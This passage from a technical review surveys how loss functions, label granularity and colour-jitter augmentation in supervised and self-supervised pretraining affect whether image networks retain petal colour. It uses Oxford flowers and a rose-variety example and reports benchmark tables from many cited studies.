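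The same effect appears in weaker form in ordinary classifiers. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine losses. They then tested the frozen representations with linear probes on other image sets and, separately, fine-tuned the networks. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and two narrower tasks for five of the losses.

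| Loss | ImageNet | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| With label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| With stronger final-layer weight penalty | 77.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 91.4% |

(Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. Cosine softmax scores a class by the angle between the representation and the class weights, ignoring their lengths.)

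Compared with plain cross-entropy, the cosine softmax loss raises accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 23.6 points on cars. On the Oxford flowers, accuracy with frozen features drops from 94.0% to between 75% and 76%. Kornblith and colleagues found that loss functions with higher ImageNet accuracy separate the classes more sharply and reduce the variation within each class. This makes the ImageNet labels easier to assign but removes differences that another task may need.

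The pets column fits this explanation. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that most of the cat and dog breeds in the pets collection are themselves ImageNet classes, whereas ImageNet has only ten broad classes for the 196 models in the cars collection. Separating ImageNet classes more sharply therefore does little harm to the breeds but merges many of the car models.

The damage is also confined to the later layers. Networks trained with different losses had much the same representations in about the first two-thirds of their layers. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, the choice of loss hardly mattered. With its features frozen, the squared-error network classified less than half of the flowers correctly. After fine-tuning, it reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for the cross-entropy network.

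### Keeping differences between individual images

One fix is to add a training objective that depends on details the labels do not cover. Xue and colleagues combined a supervised loss with an unsupervised one that pulls together the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. With a weight of 0.8 on the supervised loss, accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%.

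Touvron and colleagues' method, Grafit, adds two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{knn}} + L_{\text{inst}}$$

The first uses the coarse labels. For each photograph $i$, it treats every other photograph $j$ as a possible neighbour, with a probability $p_{ij}$ that rises with their similarity, and takes

$$L_{\text{knn}} = -\log \sum_{j\,:\,y_j = y_i} p_{ij}$$

where $y$ is the coarse label. This is low if the nearest photographs have the right label, so a class may form several separate clusters. The second term, the *instance loss*, trains the network to give altered copies of one photograph similar representations, which encourages it to keep details specific to that photograph.

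Class collapse would still satisfy both terms perfectly, because if all images in a class have the same representation, so do copies of a single photograph. The benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds, as in Xue and colleagues' analysis, rather than from ruling out collapse.

After training on the 127 coarse ImageNet classes, Grafit's nearest-neighbour search gave the right original class for 69.1% of photographs, up from 54.7% with cross-entropy alone. The instance loss without labels gave 41.7%, so the coarse labels also helped. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports a similar result with 11 coarse classes. Training on those labels alone did worse than training to tell individual images apart, but combining the two raised the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour had the right fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%.

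Touvron and colleagues also tested living species, using the iNaturalist 2018 photographs, which are labelled at every level of biological classification. They trained a network on each level and measured how often they could identify which of the 8,142 species a photograph showed from its nearest neighbours. For comparison, they ran ClusterFit+, their improved version of an earlier method that trains on automatically formed groups of similar images.

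| Training labels | ClusterFit+ | Grafit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| 6 kingdoms | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| 57 classes | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| 272 orders | 32.7% | 42.7% |
| 1,118 families | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| 4,401 genera | 44.7% | 61.9% |
| 8,142 species | 43.4% | 67.7% |

When trained on genus labels, Grafit scores within six points of its result with species labels. When trained on only six kingdom labels, it identifies about a fifth of the photographs, slightly fewer than ClusterFit+. The instance loss helps most when the labels are fairly close to the distinction needed.

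On the Oxford flowers, Grafit pretrained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 98.2%, compared with 96.2% for ordinary pretraining. The instance loss may have contributed nothing to this gain, because a version of the method without it also scored 98.2%.

If the random alterations include colour changes, an instance loss may also weaken the colour cue the nursery needs for the roses.

### Choosing classes that resemble the task

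The other repair is to pretrain on labels closer to the target. Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, drew on ImageNet and on the 2017 iNaturalist collection, which has 5,089 classes of living things, 2,101 of them plants. To choose among the classes, they measured how far each set of photographs was from the target task with the *Earth Mover's Distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another:

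$$d(S,T) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the average representations of pretraining class $i$ and target class $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them in the plan that minimizes the total of amount times distance. A network already trained on another large collection produced the representations. For a single candidate class, the formula reduces to that class's average distance from the target classes, weighted by the number of photographs in each. Cui and colleagues ranked the candidates by this distance and kept the closest.

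They selected two sets of classes. The larger set had 832 classes and combined the 200 closest to each of seven target collections, including the Oxford flowers. The smaller set had 585, mainly those closest to two bird collections, with some chosen for dogs, cars and aircraft. They pretrained a network from scratch on each set and then fine-tuned all its layers.

| Pretraining classes | Flowers | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
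|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 | 96.3% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 91.3% |
| iNaturalist, 5,089 | 97.6% | 89.3% | 78.5% | 88.3% |
| Both, 6,089 | 97.1% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 91.4% |
| Selection of 832 | 97.7% | 86.4% | 84.7% | 91.4% |
| Selection of 585 | 97.4% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 90.6% |

Pretraining on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet removes over a third of the errors on both flowers and birds. Accuracy on dogs drops because ImageNet has far more breeds. Combining the two collections gives the network more photographs and classes, but its accuracy on flowers, birds and dogs is between the accuracies from pretraining on each collection alone. Huh and colleagues found something similar when they divided ImageNet into mostly living things and mostly objects. When they retrained only the last layer, a network pretrained on one half did better on that half than a network pretrained on all of ImageNet.

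Training classes do not always have to resemble flowers closely. Training on the selection of 585 classes gave better results on flowers than training on ImageNet, even though none of the 585 was chosen for flowers. Learning to separate one group of similar things may strengthen features that help separate another. *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015) offers a related explanation for why networks trained to predict the words in Flickr captions did worse on flowers than networks trained on ImageNet. It suggests that ImageNet's many narrow classes made the difference. Hardly any of those classes are flowers, so the useful practice would have come from others, such as dogs and birds.

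Narrow labels can even help with broad tasks. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that networks pretrained on the most specific labels in ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet, transferred better to the usual 1,000 classes than networks pretrained on coarser labels for the same photographs. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports the same advantage. The 2023 paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common or easy features well, while one trained on fine labels also learns the rarer ones. The rarer features help with difficult photographs in which the common ones are faint or absent. The benefit depends on whether the label hierarchy is meaningful and how well the pretraining labels match the target task.

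Choosing pretraining classes by their visual similarity to the nursery's roses would favour classes of flowers, but a species label stays the same whatever colour a variety has. The similarity measure also relies on an existing representation, and if that representation encodes petal colour only weakly, the measured distance will barely reflect it. The nursery would do better with pretraining classes that differ in petal colour, even if the flowers are not roses.

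### Whether the colour of a rose would survive

A network trained on broad labels is most likely to lose a cue that varies within the training classes, does not help to separate them, and takes several steps of computation to extract. The hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's lists of digits took several steps to extract, and it nearly disappeared even though it predicted the label well. Petal colour is much easier to extract, since a probe can read plain colours from a network with random weights.

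In a network trained only to distinguish roses, dogs and cars, little else would preserve colour information, and long training with a loss that pulls images of the same class towards similar features could remove most of it. Colour helps identify some ImageNet classes, such as lemons and red foxes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet is more likely to represent a rose's colour weakly than not at all. None of these experiments measured how well a probe reads petal colour within a single class of flower, so the estimate for roses is based on results for drawn shapes, car models and species.

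## Pretraining that teaches a network to ignore colour

A network trained on broad labels represents petal colour only weakly because little in the training preserves it. Some methods of *self-supervised learning*, which needs no human labels, go further and train the network to ignore colour. They train it to match altered copies of the same photograph, and the alterations usually include colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours. If training keeps pairing a red copy of a rose with a yellow copy of the same rose, the network may represent the nursery's two varieties almost alike.

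Several teams have tested such networks on the Oxford flowers, and some have measured how much colour information the networks keep. No team compared two kinds of flower that differ only in colour, but their experiments are closer to the rose problem than experiments that use broad labels.

### How the matching works

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, whose set of alterations many later methods adopted. The program takes a batch of $N$ photographs, 4,096 in most of their experiments, and makes two copies of each. It crops each copy at random to between 8% and 100% of the original area, flips some copies, changes the colours and blurs about half the copies. A network called the encoder computes a representation of each copy. A second, much smaller network, the *projection head*, turns the representation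 into another list of numbers, $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when copy $i$ resembles copy $j$ and no other. After pretraining, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

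Each copy has an 80% chance of colour jitter, which at full strength can shift its hues by up to 72 degrees in either direction and multiply its saturation by 0.2 to 1.8. Each copy then has a 20% chance of being turned grey. Red and yellow are 60 degrees apart on the colour circle, so jitter can turn a red rose yellow in one copy and leave it red in the other. In 36% of pairs, at least one copy is grey, so hue can't help match them.

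Discarding hue lowers the loss in the following small example. Suppose one copy of a red rose has come out yellow, the other is still red, and the batch also contains a yellow car. Let the similarity of two copies be 1 if they agree in every feature the representation records, 0.5 if they agree in one of two equally weighted features, and 0 if they agree in none. With $\tau = 0.5$ and only the red copy and the car as candidates, the loss for the yellow copy is as follows.

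| Representation records | Colours unchanged | One copy turned yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Hue only | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Hue and shape | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Shape only | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Without colour changes, all three representations do equally well, so the network can minimise the loss without learning shape. When the colours change, any weight on hue raises the loss, because it makes the yellow rose look partly like the yellow car.

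The training still gives the network some reason to use colour. If a batch contains a red rose and a yellow rose of the same shape, telling them apart would lower the loss. The difference in hue between petal and leaf could help the network do this, since it remains after colour jitter, though not in a grey copy.

### Why SimCLR needs strong colour changes

Two crops of the same photograph tend to contain similar colours. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel values for several crops of two photographs and found that the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops relies on these colour differences and so learns little about shape.

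Colour changes also work poorly without cropping. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR results in which a linear probe on ImageNet reached 56.3% after pretraining with both alterations, but only 18.8% with colour changes alone. In the paper's simplified model, a crop often contains a single kind of object, and changing the colours can then bring crops of that kind of object from different photographs closer together. Changing the colours has less effect if a copy contains several kinds of object.

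Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour changes, both for SimCLR and for ordinary training with labels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which they measured with a linear probe for SimCLR.

| Strength of colour changes | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger colour changes help SimCLR but slightly harm the network trained with labels. Training with labels does not involve matching crops, so colour cannot serve as a shortcut for that task, and the network has less to gain from losing it. There was therefore a good reason to weaken colour in SimCLR, at least for a network that would later recognise ImageNet's classes.

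### What survives before and after the projection head

The loss applies to the output of the projection head, and the user keeps the representation that enters the head, so the head can discard colour while the encoder retains it. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to identify which alterations a copy had undergone, using either the representation or the head's output. For this test they added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the pretraining alterations.

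| What the small network predicts | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or grey | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| With or without noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edges only | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The encoder's representation still contains a good deal of information about rotation, but almost none remains after the head. This helps to explain why linear probes on ImageNet did over ten points better before the head than after it.

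The result for colour is harder to interpret. The small network only had to detect whether a copy was grey, and it could do this nearly as well from the head's output as from its input. A representation could pass this test by recording an image's saturation but not its hue. The head's output is therefore not fully invariant to colour changes, but the test does not establish whether the encoder could tell a red rose from a yellow one.

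### Colour information at increasing jitter strength

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, measured colour more directly. They used SimSiam, a method that matches two copies of a photograph without comparing them with other photographs. An additional small network predicts the representation of one copy from that of the other. If it predicts as well as possible, the average loss for a photograph $x$ is

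$$\text{Var}_{\omega}\left(f(t_\omega(x))\right)$$

where $t_\omega$ is an alteration with random settings $\omega$ and $f$ is the representation. The loss is thus the amount by which the representation varies between altered copies, and any response to a random change of hue adds to it. (The same list of numbers for every photograph would bring the loss to zero. Updating the network through only one of the two copies at a time prevents this in practice.)

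The team pretrained 18-layer networks on STL-10, with jitter ranging from a quarter of the usual strength to twice as strong as usual. They then estimated the mutual information between the images' colour histograms and their representations, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. As jitter increased, the representations carried less information about colour, and linear probes became less accurate on the Oxford flowers and on photographs of food.

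In a second test, the researchers swapped the red, green and blue channels of images and trained a linear probe to identify which of the six possible orders each image had. Using the SimSiam representation, the probe was only 24.66% accurate, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This task is easier than separating the roses because swapping channels changes leaves and skies as well as petals, but harder because the probe has to work across all sorts of subjects. Even so, the result suggests that a linear probe could extract little information about hue from this network.

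Lee and colleagues argue that training with labels has the same effect if it includes colour jitter, because the network must give every altered copy the same label. Their evidence for this is less direct. They trained a 50-layer network with labels on 100 ImageNet classes, and a linear probe scored 76.09% on the flowers. Adding an objective that preserves information about cropping and colour raised the score to 78.22%, but the gain could come partly from the information about cropping. Colour jitter did no harm in the earlier tests on the Oxford flowers by Singh and colleagues and by Lengyel and colleagues, but those networks were trained on the flower labels themselves, which favours any features that separate the flowers. Pretraining on other images does not ensure that the network learns those features.

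### Opposite effects on general images and flowers

In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) separated the components of the colour changes usually applied in pretraining. They pretrained 18-layer networks with SimSiam on CIFAR-100 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on Oxford flowers images shrunk to the same size. All the networks also trained on cropped, flipped and blurred images.

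| Colour changes in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Usual jitter and greyscale | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Usual jitter, no greyscale | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| Hue and saturation only | 32.46% | 39.11% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.78% | 41.96% |

The usual colour changes raise accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-100 and lower it by 6.47 points on flowers. (The paper's text gives 12.75 points as the gain on flowers from removing colour changes, but in its table that is the gain from a different kind of jitter.) The general classes in CIFAR-100 include many man-made things, such as chairs, that are hard to identify by colour. A network that can't match copies of an image by colour has to learn shapes and textures, which help with these classes. A flower shrunk to 32 pixels has lost most of its fine shape and texture, so colour is among the best clues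 left, and the same training makes the network less able to use it.

Most of both effects appears to depend on the greyscale copies. Without them, the results are almost the same as with no colour changes at all, which fits the limits of jitter described above. However, changing only brightness and contrast lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by ten points compared with no colour changes, and the colour shortcut does not obviously explain why. The researchers trained with a single fixed random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

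The harm to accuracy on flowers also depends on image size. When Zini and colleagues pretrained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, a network trained with the usual colour changes scored 46.27% on flowers, compared with 37.65% for one trained without them. Better shape features evidently made up for the loss of colour. After pretraining on the full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, a network trained with the usual colour changes scored 93.16%.

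A network can reach such a score while hardly using colour. The team took a network pretrained with the usual colour changes, with a final layer trained on normal flower photographs, and converted the test photographs to grey. Accuracy fell only from 92.73% to 89.51%. (The starting figure differs slightly from one test to another.) Identifying the Oxford flowers seldom requires colour, so testing on them cannot show how badly such a network might do on two roses of the same shape. The test also does not prove that the representation lacks colour information, since the final layer may have given that information little weight.

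Results for SimCLR itself are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues compared a 50-layer SimCLR network with one trained on labels. With a linear probe, SimCLR scored 91.2% on flowers, 3.5 points below the labelled network. On car models, which people do not tell apart by colour, it scored 16.4 points lower. Both networks were trained on images with the same colour changes, so jitter explains neither gap. After fine-tuning on flowers, SimCLR scored 97.0% and the labelled network 97.6%.

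### Separate spaces for separate changes

Researchers have tried several ways to keep colour information without losing the help jitter gives in learning shape. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that colour jitter can hurt performance on tasks such as telling red cars from yellow ones. The paper's method, LooC ("leave-one-out contrastive learning"), uses several projection heads on one encoder. The output of each head is a separate *embedding space*. One space is insensitive to every alteration, and each of the others is sensitive to exactly one alteration.

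Suppose the alterations are colour jitter and rotation. The program makes two copies of a photograph of a red rose, the first turned on its side and shifted to orange, the second with the same colour shift but a new random rotation. In the colour-sensitive space, training pulls these two copies together and pushes away copies of the same rose with other colour changes, as well as all copies of other photographs. The network must record hue to separate the orange copies from a pink copy of the same rose. In the rotation-sensitive space, the matching copies share their rotation and differ in colour. All the heads read from the same encoder, so the encoder has to keep information about both colour and rotation.

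Xiao and colleagues tested the idea first on rotation. They pretrained 50-layer networks on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using MoCo, a method much like SimCLR that compares each copy with a stored list of earlier ones. A linear probe identified which of four orientations an image was in with 61.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43.3% when they added rotation to the pretraining alterations, but was 65.2% with LooC and the same rotations. They did not run an equivalent test for colour.

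The colour-sensitive space helped only slightly with flowers. In LooC results quoted by Lee and colleagues, it raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 36.7% to 40.1%, but accuracy on flowers, with ten labelled photographs of each kind, rose only from 77.3% to 77.6%. A rotation-sensitive space raised flower accuracy more, to 79.3%. The jitter in these experiments shifted hues by at most half as much as SimCLR's, so the original method may have discarded less colour information.

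After pretraining with changes of colour, rotation and texture, Xiao and colleagues also joined the outputs of all the heads into one list and trained linear probes on parts of it.

| Embedding spaces used | 1,010 species | Flowers, ten photographs each |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive space only | 38.5% | 77.6% |
| With colour-sensitive space | 42.9% | 79.5% |
| With rotation-sensitive space | 41.4% | 80.0% |
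| With texture-sensitive space | 43.0% | 80.5% |
| All four | 45.9% | 81.9% |

Every space helps, but the colour space is no more useful for flowers than the others. Part of the gain comes from having more heads. A version of MoCo with several heads and the same alterations, but no specialised spaces, scored 43.4% on the species and 80.5% on the flowers.

LooC needs an additional copy of each photograph for every alteration it protects. The network has to process these extra copies but does not have to learn from them directly, so they add little to the memory it needs. Other researchers have applied the idea to new kinds of data. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) uses separate spaces so that a network for satellite images can retain information about the seasons, and *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) does the same for alterations to music. According to *InfoNCE* (2024), Zhang and Ma (2022) applied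 the matching loss at several depths of the network, with a different set of alterations at each.

### Predicting how two copies differ

Lee and colleagues kept the usual two copies and gave the network a second task. Their method, AugSelf, records the settings that produced each copy. For colour jitter these are four numbers, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A small additional network then has to predict the difference between the two copies' settings from their representations. The total loss is

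$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda \left\| \phi\left(f(v_1), f(v_2)\right) - (\omega_1 - \omega_2) \right\|^2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the copies, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ their settings, $\phi$ the additional network and $\lambda$ the weight of the second task. (The formula shows the term for colour. A similar one covers the position and size of the crop.) If one copy of a rose is redder than the other, $\phi$ can detect this only if the representations differ, so the encoder has to record something about hue. The matching loss applies after the projection head, which can still discard it.

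In the STL-10 experiment, AugSelf raised SimSiam's accuracy on the flowers from 59.19% to 72.18%. Most of the gain came from predicting the colour settings, which gave 71.08% on its own, compared with 62.05% for predicting only the crop. A network trained only to predict the colour settings, without any matching, scored 54.42%, not far below SimSiam. On the test with swapped channels, AugSelf raised accuracy from 24.66% to 60.49%, which is the clearest evidence that it restores colour information in a form that a linear probe can use.

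The gain was much smaller when Lee and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on the 100 ImageNet classes, with AugSelf raising SimSiam's accuracy on flowers from 88.06% to 90.70%. They say the method adds negligible computation to training. It needs alterations that a few numbers can describe, so it can't use those produced by a generative network, for example.

Comparing it with LooC is difficult. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the MoCo baseline from the LooC experiments and got the same accuracy on ImageNet's 100 classes. On flowers, with five labelled photographs of each kind, they got 78.5%, while the LooC experiments had 67.9%. This difference between two runs of nominally the same method is several times larger than the gain either team reports on this flower test.

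### Jitter that imitates real light

Zini and colleagues changed the jitter instead of adding a task. Their *Planckian jitter* alters a photograph's colours only in ways that a change of lighting might. It picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, uses Planck's law to calculate the colour of light from an ideal glowing body at that temperature, and multiplies each channel by the strength of that light in that channel, as in the earlier example of a petal in evening light. The method treats the original light as white. It then varies brightness and contrast, but makes no grey copies.

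Such changes range from orange light to blue and leave different petals distinct. In an invented example, a red petal's green value is one eighth of its red value, and a yellow petal's is seven eighths. If the light changes these ratios by a third in either direction, the red petal's ratio stays below 0.17 and the yellow petal's stays above 0.58. Ordinary colour jitter, which shifts hues by up to 72 degrees, can make the petals swap colours.

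With pretraining on CIFAR-100, Planckian jitter scored 42.75% on the small flower images, compared with 30.00% for the usual colour changes and 36.47% for no colour changes. On CIFAR-100 itself it scored 47.31%, 12.6 points below the usual changes. Zini and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods. With all three, the usual changes gave better results on CIFAR-100 and Planckian jitter gave better results on flowers, although the difference on flowers was only 1.4 points with VICReg.

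With pretraining on ImageNet, the result for flowers reversed. Planckian jitter scored 90.29% and the usual changes scored 93.16%. The researchers suspected that shape and texture matter more in larger images. To test this without retraining the classifiers, they shrank the flower photographs and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail.

| Flowers shrunk to | Usual colour changes | Planckian jitter |
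|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels (full size) | 91.90% | 89.22% |
| 128 pixels | 91.43% | 89.04% |
| 64 pixels | 49.23% | 70.13% |
| 32 pixels | 7.74% | 23.11% |

The network with Planckian jitter keeps more of its accuracy when detail is lost, as one would expect if it relies more on colour. But on grey versions of the flowers its accuracy fell from 88.97% to 21.38%, while the network with the usual changes lost about three points. Relying on colour would help with the two roses, provided that the light in the nursery varies no more than the jitter does.

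### Joining two representations

A network that uses colour heavily and one that hardly uses it make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. Zini and colleagues pretrained one network with each kind of jitter, joined their representations end to end, and trained a linear probe on the result. As a control, they did the same with two networks that were both pretrained with the usual colour changes. The table shows the results after pretraining on ImageNet.

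| Pretraining | Flowers | Birds | Fruit and vegetables | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual changes | 93.16% | 54.52% | 67.63% | 71.44% |
| Planckian jitter | 90.29% | 56.28% | 65.84% | 77.42% |
| Usual changes, two networks | 93.13% | 56.16% | 70.59% | 73.47% |
| One network of each kind | 93.99% | 60.70% | 74.73% | 80.49% |

The mixed pair has the highest accuracy on all four image sets, and the control shows that doubling the list's length accounts for less than half of the gain. The gain on flowers is under one point because the usual changes already did well. On the small images, where colour matters more, the mixed pair reached 51.66% on flowers, nearly nine points more than Planckian jitter alone. It reached 63.54% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.93% for the usual changes.

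Joining the representations means pretraining and running two networks, which partly learn the same features. For the nursery, adding a much simpler colour measurement, such as the average hue of the petals, to an existing network might take less computation. Like Nilsback and Zisserman's colour measurement, it would need a way to find the flower in the photograph.

### Later methods

More recent work mostly pursues equivariance. In *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025) noted that methods of this kind usually have one projection head for matching copies and another for predicting how an alteration changes the representation, and that the two heads tend to learn much of the same information. In their method, STAR, both tasks share a pool of small heads, and the network computes each head's weight for each photograph and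 task. The heads are used only in pretraining, so STAR adds no computation when the finished encoder is used.

The team also ran the older methods for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the Oxford flowers. EquiMod and CARE are two other equivariant methods.

| Method | Pretrained on STL-10 | Pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 60.27% | 88.37% |
| AugSelf | 68.54% | 89.70% |
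| EquiMod | 67.07% | 90.33% |
| CARE | 65.84% | 75.84% |
| STAR | 73.99% | 91.45% |

STAR improves on SimCLR by almost 14 points in the smaller experiment and by about three in the larger one. AugSelf's advantage also shrinks, and CARE goes from beating SimCLR to falling far behind it. The two experiments use different photographs and networks of different depths, so the table can't show which difference is responsible. Still, the results make it doubtful that the large gains on STL-10 would carry over to networks trained on millions of photographs.

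Adding equivariance has had mixed results on the full ImageNet. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compared several equivariant additions to a later version of MoCo, using two copies of each photograph throughout, and found that some of them lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Its own method raised accuracy by 0.84 points. It applies the equivariance loss to a layer near the middle of the network and trains the later layers with only the matching loss. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) reports that equivariance helps classification less than it helps tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image. These results concern many kinds of alteration, and neither paper's main finding is about colour.

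For the nursery, accuracy on general classes is a poor guide to choosing among these networks. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a colour histogram to a classifier's representation and lets the final layer ignore the added numbers. This makes the representation much more sensitive to colour jitter without changing any predictions. Two networks with identical ImageNet scores could therefore differ greatly in what they record about a rose's colour.

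## How current large models do on flowers

Colour jitter harmed flower recognition most in small experiments, and the harm shrank or disappeared when networks were trained on more and larger photographs. Networks are now trained on hundreds of millions of photographs or more, and several identify the Oxford flowers almost without error. This accuracy does not show whether they record petal colour, because shape and texture are enough to recognise most of these flowers.

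### Keeping colour at the expense of shape

A network that keeps colour information can do worse on flowers than one that mostly ignores it. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021) found this in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They pretrained three 50-layer networks on ImageNet with MoCo, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. The networks differed only in how the copies were altered. One trained with spatial changes (cropping and flipping), one with appearance changes (colour jitter, greyscale and blur), and one with the usual mixture of both.

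The team measured each network's response to hue by comparing its representations of 1,000 photographs before and after a change of hue. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the change made no difference. They then trained linear probes on the Oxford flowers, and did the same for a network trained with labels and one with random weights.

| Network | Similarity after hue change | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
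| Spatial changes only | 0.42 | 74% |
| Appearance changes only | 0.99 | 20% |
| Usual mixture | 0.93 | 83% |
| Trained with labels | 0.64 | 86% |
| Random weights | 0.60 | 21% |

A network trained with the usual mixture of image changes responds little to hue, yet it beats the colour-sensitive network by nine points. The likely reason is that a network trained without colour changes can rely on the colour shortcut that SimCLR's designers had noticed, and so learns less about shape. The experiment therefore compares a network with good colour features and poor shape features to one with the reverse, and shape features are more useful on these flowers.

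Colour still seems to help on flowers. Training with spatial changes alone, instead of the usual mixture, raises the error rate on flowers by about half, from 17% to 26%. It doubles the error rate on the ten general classes of CIFAR-10 and nearly triples it on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 kinds of object. This is consistent with colour making up for some of the missing shape information on flowers and for less of it elsewhere. The network trained with labels did best, and it responded to hue far more than the network trained with the usual mixture, so a network can learn good shape features without discarding hue.

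The network trained only with appearance changes did no better than random weights, but this is weak evidence of how well a colour-blind network could do. Without cropping, the two copies of a photograph line up exactly, so the network can match them by where the light and dark areas are, without learning anything useful about flowers.

Even this network kept some colour information. Ericsson and colleagues trained non-linear probes to predict the colour of an object in computer-drawn scenes. The probes explained 93% of the variation in colour from the spatial network's representation and 56% from the appearance network's, even though the appearance network's representation barely changed when hue did. A representation with a similarity of 0.99 can therefore still contain a weak colour signal that a probe trained on 20,480 images can find.

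Joining the representations did not help with flowers. The spatial and appearance networks together scored 68%, six points below the spatial network alone, and all three networks together scored 81%, two points below the usual mixture. A linear probe could in principle give the extra numbers no weight, but it has to learn this from a few thousand photographs, and the appearance network's numbers were almost useless for flowers. Zini and colleagues did gain accuracy by joining two networks, but each of those was good at flowers by itself. In Ericsson and colleagues' tests, joining helped on tasks that depend on position. For locating points on a face, the share of variation explained rose from 47% with the usual mixture to 65% with all three networks.

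### Colour changes matter less with more data

Larger training sets might make colour jitter unnecessary if it is needed only to make small networks learn shape. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a self-supervised method from Meta. DINOv2 trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated average of itself on different crops of a photograph, and to predict the representations of hidden patches. Its standard version also applies colour jitter, greyscale, blur and other changes to each crop independently.

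The team pretrained versions of a large network on 142 million photographs. In a "shared" version, all the crops of a photograph received the same colour changes. Training still included photographs in many colours, but ignoring colour did not help the network match crops. Two other versions used only cropping, one at varying scale and one at fixed scale. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet and on the iNaturalist 2018 species.

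| Changes in pretraining | ImageNet | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 73.6% |
| Shared by all crops | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Crops only, varying scale | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Crops only, fixed scale | 83.4% | 71.4% |

Leaving out the colour changes lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about one point. Moutakanni and colleagues cite a loss of 27.6 points for SimCLR trained on ImageNet alone. They argue that the changes help mainly by making a small collection of photographs more varied, and much less by making the network invariant. The species results fit this explanation, since the shared version does as well as the standard one and accuracy falls only when the added variety is removed too.

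Part of the loss in earlier, smaller experiments may also have come from unsuitable settings. Pretraining on ImageNet alone, with crops of varying scale, reached 49.6% on ImageNet with settings meant for large collections and 78.7% with settings tuned for this smaller one.

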